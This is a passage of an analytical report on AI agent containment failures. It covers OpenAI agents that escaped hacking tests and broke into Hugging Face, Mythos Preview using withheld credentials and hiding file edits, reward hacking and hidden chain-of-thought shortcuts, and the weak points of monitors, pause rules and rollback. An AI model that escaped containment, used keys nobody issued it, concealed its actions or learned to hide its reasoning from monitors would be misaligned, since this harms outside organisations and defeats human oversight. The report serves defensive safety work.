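An agent can also affect systems it has no power to change. Futurism reports that an agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without approval from the employee who had prompted it. The agent made no technical change itself, but its advice was wrong and another employee followed it. As a result, for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive data they had no permission to view.

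### Automated trading

All the agents discussed so far had a task that guided their actions, so they can't show that infrastructure can fail without functional wanting. Older automation comes closer to showing this, and two famous examples come from stock markets.

On 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index fell by about 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In a joint report that autumn, the two US market regulators traced the crash to a program that an investment company had used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. Futures prices stopped falling after an exchange's safety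 mechanism paused trading for five seconds. Economists have since disputed how much of the crash this program caused.

Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, had a simpler failure on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of 2013, Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders set off a disused routine. The routine should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but an earlier change had cut it off from the count of shares traded. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but these were not designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the other seven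 servers, which spread the fault to them.

Knight is the better example of failure without wanting. The 2010 selling program steered by a stored target, as a thermostat does, but Knight's routine had lost even the number it needed to determine when to stop.

But Knight's routine wasn't optimising anything either. It repeated a faulty instruction, so its failure shows that automation can do enormous damage without wanting, but not whether optimisation alone can. The Flash Crash is closer to the question, since many of the programs involved were optimising for profit. It is still an imperfect example. The crash came from programs that were each doing roughly what their owners had designed them to do, so a separate limit around each program would not have caught it.

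The most serious difference between the trading programs and the AI agents is what happens when somebody intervenes. A five-second pause was enough to calm the futures market, and Knight's losses ended once its staff disconnected the system. Neither program searched for another way to trade. OpenAI's agents built a new message board after the company erased the old one, and DeepSeek's agent searched for a way around a restriction on files. An emergency stop that works on a trading program may therefore be inadequate for an agent, unless it removes every route the agent could use at once.

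### A common form

Outside the hacking tests, these failures look much alike. The agent or program usually has valid credentials. Replit's agent had access to the live database, Mythos Preview could end jobs on the server, and Knight's routine traded through the firm's own connections. It works through services that other people also use, such as a booking system, a file system or a stock exchange. Each step, taken alone, looks like routine work, such as ending a job, searching for a text or placing an order.

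The harm tends to show up first as load, cost or an outage. DeepSeek's agents crashed machines and filled storage. ROME's mining ran up the bill, although the firewall flagged the traffic. Heavy use by OpenAI's agents brought down the package service days before anyone understood what they were using it for. An operator who sees a full disk or a crashed server will suspect a bug or heavy traffic before suspecting an agent, much as Alibaba's team first suspected an intruder.

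Stolen information does not fit this description. A database still works normally after someone copies it, and the companies that Claude broke into saw no sign that anything was wrong. The pattern may also partly reflect how people find these cases. People notice outages and large bills, so these are bound to be common among recorded failures. There may be many quiet failures like Anthropic's, which the company found only by searching its own files.

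The form of a failure is also weak evidence of its cause. Lu and Bengio sort the failures in the 2026 incidents into those of the model and those of the system around it, and put several in both groups. The gym agent could cancel a stranger's place only because it was ready to do so and the booking service failed to check permissions. Fixing either problem would have prevented the harm.

### A hypothetical case: keeping a cloud service fast and cheap

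In one hypothetical case, a company assigns an AI agent to keep its online shop's computing fast and cheap. The agent's account lets it start and stop machines, change settings and read bills. Its score combines the shop's response time with the monthly bill, currently $10,000, of the team that runs the shop. The company tells the agent to leave other teams' systems alone, but doesn't tell it to keep the backups, because everyone assumes it will.

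| Hypothetical step | Nearest recorded case | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| The agent shuts down machines that look idle, some of which another team is using. Saving: $1,500 | Mythos Preview ended every user's evaluations | Closely |
| It deletes old backups from shared storage. Saving: $1,200 | An agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's data to free up space | Closely, but only in a test |
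| When a permission stops it, it uses a more powerful key that it has found | Mythos Preview obtained credentials that Anthropic had withheld | Closely |
| It moves nightly jobs to machines that another team pays for. Saving: $2,000 | ROME diverted processors to mining; OpenAI's agents took over an environment that a Modal customer had rented | Partly, as neither was cutting a bill |
| It turns off detailed logging, which costs money and slows the shop. Saving: $800 | None | No precedent |
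| Other teams' agents start new machines to replace the lost ones, and the extra load sets off further changes | The Flash Crash, among trading programs | No precedent among AI agents |
| The shop fails on a busy day, and the company cannot recover its orders without the backups | The gym agent could not restore one booking; Lemkin did recover his data | No precedent on this scale |

"No precedent" means only that none of the cases above matches the step. Companies don't publish most of their outages, so a match may well exist. Mythos Preview once kept its changes to some files out of their edit history, and the agents at OpenAI faked command results, but both were concealing particular actions. Switching off a log to save money would conceal everything it would have recorded, without any intention to conceal. The whole chain is also less likely than any single step in it, and no recorded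 case contains all of it.

Until the shop fails, the agent looks like a success. The team's bill has fallen from $10,000 to $4,500. But $2,000 of the $5,500 saved has moved to another team's budget, and another $2,000 came from cutting backups and logs, whose value isn't reflected in anyone's score until something goes wrong. The other team may notice a missing machine or a higher bill, but it has no obvious reason to connect either with the shop.

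Much of this requires very little wanting. A plain search program that tried settings and kept the ones that lowered the bill would also turn off the logs and delete the backups, if both were on its list of settings. It would do this without understanding what a backup is for, just as Thompson's circuit had no understanding of its power supply. The same program could not have used the key, because a key found in somebody's files is not a setting, and using one takes some understanding of what keys do.

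An engineer can make the search program much safer by removing the backups from its list. An agent with a command line has no such list, so the engineer has to limit what its account can reach. That limit can fail if someone has left credentials with broader access where the agent can find them.

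## Recognising a failure before its effects become irreversible

OpenAI had several chances to notice that containment had failed before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May 2026, according to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a network scan, a search for machines and services that respond. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

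| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Use of the message board and forbidden internet access | No reported halt |
| 27 June | Alert about a network scan | Traced it to a test and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Package service failed; agents had administrator access to it | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | Resumed its hacking tests |
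| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by AI agents | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | Made the link to the break-in |

Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the link to Hugging Face, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

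At Hugging Face, the agents went from first running code to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

### How Hugging Face noticed

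Hugging Face found the break-in by combining several security records, none of which was enough to reveal it alone. Its software collects these records from across the company, and a language model sorts them to separate real threats from everyday noise. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse the attackers' activity log in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial AI models refused this work because the log contained real attack code, so the company used an open model on its own machines.

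Even so, the attackers were still copying data almost 33 hours after they first ran code on a production server. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had caused the damage, and OpenAI didn't know that its agents had caused any. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

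*谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, describes a later test in which about 40 Gemini agents tested by the company Trajectory Labs probed the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI. In this case too, the target noticed the activity itself. The next morning, the testers told Epoch AI what was happening. Developers can't count on targets to notice, since the companies that Claude broke into had noticed nothing.

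### Why staff let the tests continue

OpenAI explains only part of its staff's reasoning. It says the response leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating. It also says agents can behave in new ways that fit neither its safety category nor its security category, so recognising a problem may take several specialist teams. OpenAI is now deciding which behaviour must be reported, which teams must respond and who may order a pause, which suggests that some of these points were unclear in June.

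The setting probably misled people too. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, so a network scan could pass for the test working as planned. The attack was also harder to recognise because there was no outside attacker and no sign that the agents wanted to get away. The responders would have done better to ask whether the agents had affected anything outside the area set for them, which they plainly had by 27 June.

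In July the staff treated the problem as a software flaw, then ran more tests with agents that had the same tendencies. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than 47 hours later.

### What people can restore, revoke or recall

How much a late alarm helps depends on what the system has already done, and many recorded harms are only partly reversible. Operators can restore a deleted file from a backup or rebuild a damaged server. They can revoke a stolen key, which prevents further use but does not undo earlier use. They cannot take back a dataset that someone has copied or an idea that someone has read.

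| Recorded harm | What people restored or revoked | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face rebuilt servers and replaced credentials | Copies of private data and code |
| Agents' control of OpenAI systems | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the affected systems | Little, if OpenAI replaced every secret the agents had read |
| Replit agent's deletion of a database | Lemkin recovered the data | Lost time |
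| Mythos 5's malicious package | PyPI removed it within about an hour | It had already run on 15 outside systems |
| NanoGPT submission | OpenAI closed it | Other entrants had read the idea and used it |
| Bad advice from an agent at Meta | Meta closed the improper access after almost two hours | Whatever engineers had seen |

An effect can become irreversible without anyone noticing. An agent posted Hugging Face users' credentials on the message board at 09:41 on 10 July, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data at 04:38 the next morning. Revoking the credentials in those 19 hours might have prevented the harm, although the agents could have found other credentials. Once the agents had copied private data, replacing the credentials could only stop them from copying more.

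Revoking access also requires a complete list of what to revoke. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the attack, but six days later they found another version still running.

AI failures are more serious in industrial plants because no backup can restore a burnt-out turbine or an injured worker. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with Australian and other partners, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery such as pumps and power grids. The guidance calls for human oversight and for systems that fail safely, so that the plant can keep running if the AI goes wrong. It warns against letting large language models make safety decisions. It also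 favours sending data out of the plant for an AI to analyse over giving the AI a standing connection into the plant.

None of the recorded cases discussed so far damaged industrial equipment, so they can't be used to estimate the risk that the guidance addresses. The guidance does show that emergency stops are not always safe. Pausing a coding agent usually just delays its work, but stopping the controller of a cooling pump can itself cause damage, so the plant needs conventional controls that can take over as soon as the AI stops.

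### Signals that do not depend on motive

The July agents were working towards a passing verdict, and their reasoning hardly touched on freedom. A monitor designed to detect a wish to escape could therefore have missed them. It is safer to look for effects that would appear regardless of what the system wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

Unexpected network connections are the most direct evidence of a containment failure. They look the same whether a planning agent, a blind search or a software bug opened them, and they exposed ROME at Alibaba and the agents at AISI. Failed attempts to connect can also reveal a problem while the barrier still holds. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package service failed, and about 35 hours later agents got through. But a monitor that looks only for forbidden connections will miss those that people allowed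 by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests, and those that pass through an approved service.

An agent also leaves a clear trace when it uses credentials that nobody issued for its task. It has then gone beyond its permissions, though it may have no hostile purpose and only be collecting whatever might help. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop its tests concerned unusual account activity. OpenAI is also adding decoys, which no legitimate task should touch. A decoy such as a fake key might work well against an agent that tries everything it finds, but less well against one that suspects a trap. Neither credential monitoring nor decoys would have stopped Replit's agent, which had valid access. Shared credentials also make unauthorised use harder to detect, because the records don't show which agent used them.

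Isolated runs should not exchange anything, so a single message between them justifies an investigation. On 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, an agent asked others for a missing file. Counting messages is not enough, because their number can stay level while their content becomes more serious, as happened during OpenAI's training. Monitoring messages also won't detect an agent that works alone or one that uses a channel nobody has thought to watch.

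Unusual load is easier to measure but harder to interpret. It can reveal accidents that involve no goal outside the task, such as the endless output that filled DeepSeek's storage. But it often comes late. OpenAI's package service failed eight days after agents gained administrator access to it. It can also miss the copying of a small secret, which causes almost no load.

Success on a task thought to be impossible suggests that an agent, or a blind search, has found a way round the scorer. It may also be a real discovery, like the NanoGPT improvement, so someone has to check how the system did it. OpenAI could set an alarm for any success on the ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved. But this alarm would miss an agent that breaks out and still fails its task. It would probably have done little in July, because many agents held back flags that they expected the scorer to reject.

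### Reading the agents' reasoning

Reasoning records can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, used one language model to read another's reasoning on coding tasks where the second model, o3-mini, could cheat. Reading the reasoning could catch reward hacking far better than watching only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could act as the monitor despite being weaker than o3-mini.

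OpenAI was already monitoring reasoning in 2026, but mainly when its staff used models for coding, and much less in research tests. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about being outside the scope of their task. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and it has not published how many false alarms the system would have raised. An extra alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the run continue after a real alert two weeks before the break-in.

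Training can weaken this kind of monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's further findings that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, such words stayed about as common as before.

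Suppose these percentages describe a model that took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end. The shortcuts it mentioned would fall from 888 to about 801, while those it did not mention would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone who counted only the mentions would think the problem had shrunk by a tenth. The direction of change is clear, though the totals are rough because the signs in the solutions are an imperfect measure of shortcuts.

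Much as Ofria's organisms evolved to stop replicating during his test, the model did not need to intend this change. Training penalised reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so reasoning that left them out became more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

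Some models can also control their reasoning more easily than others. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures the ability did not yet exist. This ability makes an absence of warning signs in a model's reasoning less reassuring, though it is not evidence that the model is hiding anything. Agents can also falsify the records of their own actions, so monitors need evidence from systems that the agents cannot alter. A blind search, such as the one that evolved Thompson's circuit, produces no reasoning for monitors to read.

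### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if runs rarely cross a limit. Suppose a developer launches 30,000 runs and one in 1,000 crosses a limit, for a total of 30 crossings. A monitor that detects 95% of them raises 28.5 real alarms on average. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 29,970 runs, it adds about 300 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

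That share depends heavily on how common crossings are. The last row of the table uses 3.5%, the highest likely share of agents that joined the July attack.

| Runs that cross a limit | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 28.5 | 300 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 285 | 297 | 49% |
| 3.5 in 100 | 998 | 290 | 78% |

Most of the same monitor's alarms could therefore be correct in a hacking test with very persistent agents, while almost all of them are false in ordinary office work. Staff who learn to ignore the alarms in the office may also ignore them during the test, where doing so is far more dangerous.

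Longer runs make a false alarm more likely, even when the rate per action is low. At a rate of one in 10,000 per action, an agent that takes 1,900 actions, about as many as Mythos 5 took in its longest recorded break-in, has a 17% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

Combining signals greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a second monitor has the same accuracy, its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, and staff respond only when both raise an alarm. The 30,000 runs would then produce about 27 real alarms and three false ones, so 90% would be real, though staff would miss one or two more crossings. Real monitors will do less well, because a single faulty program may cause both strange connections and heavy load, and both monitors may miss the same hidden channel. Still, this is a good reason to use Hugging Face's method of looking for several weak signals together.

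### Pausing when in doubt

Under OpenAI's new rule, when the monitor pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that it was safe to continue.

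With the monitor in the 1-in-1,000 example, staff would have about 328 alarms to check for every 30,000 runs. At half an hour each, that is 164 hours of work, or more if several people examine each alarm. If they could not clear any of them in time, they would pause between 10 and 11 harmless runs for each real crossing. The rule would be worthwhile if the harm avoided by preventing a crossing outweighed the disruption from about 11 needless pauses. Most crossings may be too minor to meet that test, but a break-in at another company would certainly meet it, and staff rarely know within half an hour which kind they are dealing with.

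The timing looks reasonable for agents like those in July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Adding the half-hour for checking, a pause should come within about an hour. The agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

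The rule could still fail in practice. Staff who have seen ten false alarms in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. If they wrongly dismissed one real alarm in five, the monitor's effective detection rate would fall from 95% to 76%. The pause also depends on people carrying it out. OpenAI is working on a system that would end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

A pause has to stop the agents, not only close the route they are using. IT之家 reports that in the test that reached Epoch AI, agents kept finding new ways to the website after researchers blocked the old ones. Palisade's shutdown experiments are another reason to keep the stop control where agents cannot reach it.

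In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra said that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She said agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try hard to find new holes. Her point also applies to pause rules. An hour is short compared with 13 hours, but it may be too long for agents that need only 20 minutes.

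### What automatic rollback can undo

Software can respond faster than staff by saving a copy of the agent's workspace before each risky command and restoring it if something goes wrong. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) tested such a system with a very small language model working on a 250-megabyte programming project. The system ran commands it classed as safe, blocked those on a list of destructive ones, and made a copy before running any others. It restored the workspace after all 20 failures that Yan deliberately caused, and blocked all 20 destructive commands.

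Making the copy increased the average time to install a software package from 4.69 seconds to 6.51. Yan gives the increase as 14.5%, but these times imply about 39%. The delay came mostly from copying the project, so a much larger workspace would take far longer unless the storage system could save its state without copying every file.

The results are encouraging for accidents but provide little evidence about containment. The system restores the saved copy only when a command returns an error. An agent that reads a forbidden file or deletes another team's backups gets no error, so the system would keep the result. Linking rollback to a monitor's alarm would fix part of this, but the system would then have to keep the saved copies until the monitor or the staff had finished checking. Twenty successes are also too few to show that failures are rare.

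Yan also saw that small models sometimes retried a blocked command again and again. A more capable agent may try something else, as DeepSeek's did when it met a file restriction. Yan suggests telling the agent about the sandbox so that it treats a refusal as a limit and changes its plan. This might prevent confusion, but the July agents carried on even though they knew they were breaking the rules.

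Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the workspace. Restoring files does not unsend a message, as Yan acknowledges. Software can cancel some outside effects with a second action, such as shutting down a machine that the agent has rented, but no action can undo the leak of a secret once someone has read it. Actions that cannot be undone can be checked safely only before they happen, for example by holding outgoing messages until a person or another program approves them. A hold works only on exits that people know about, though, and the model that published the NanoGPT result left through a gap that nobody had known about.
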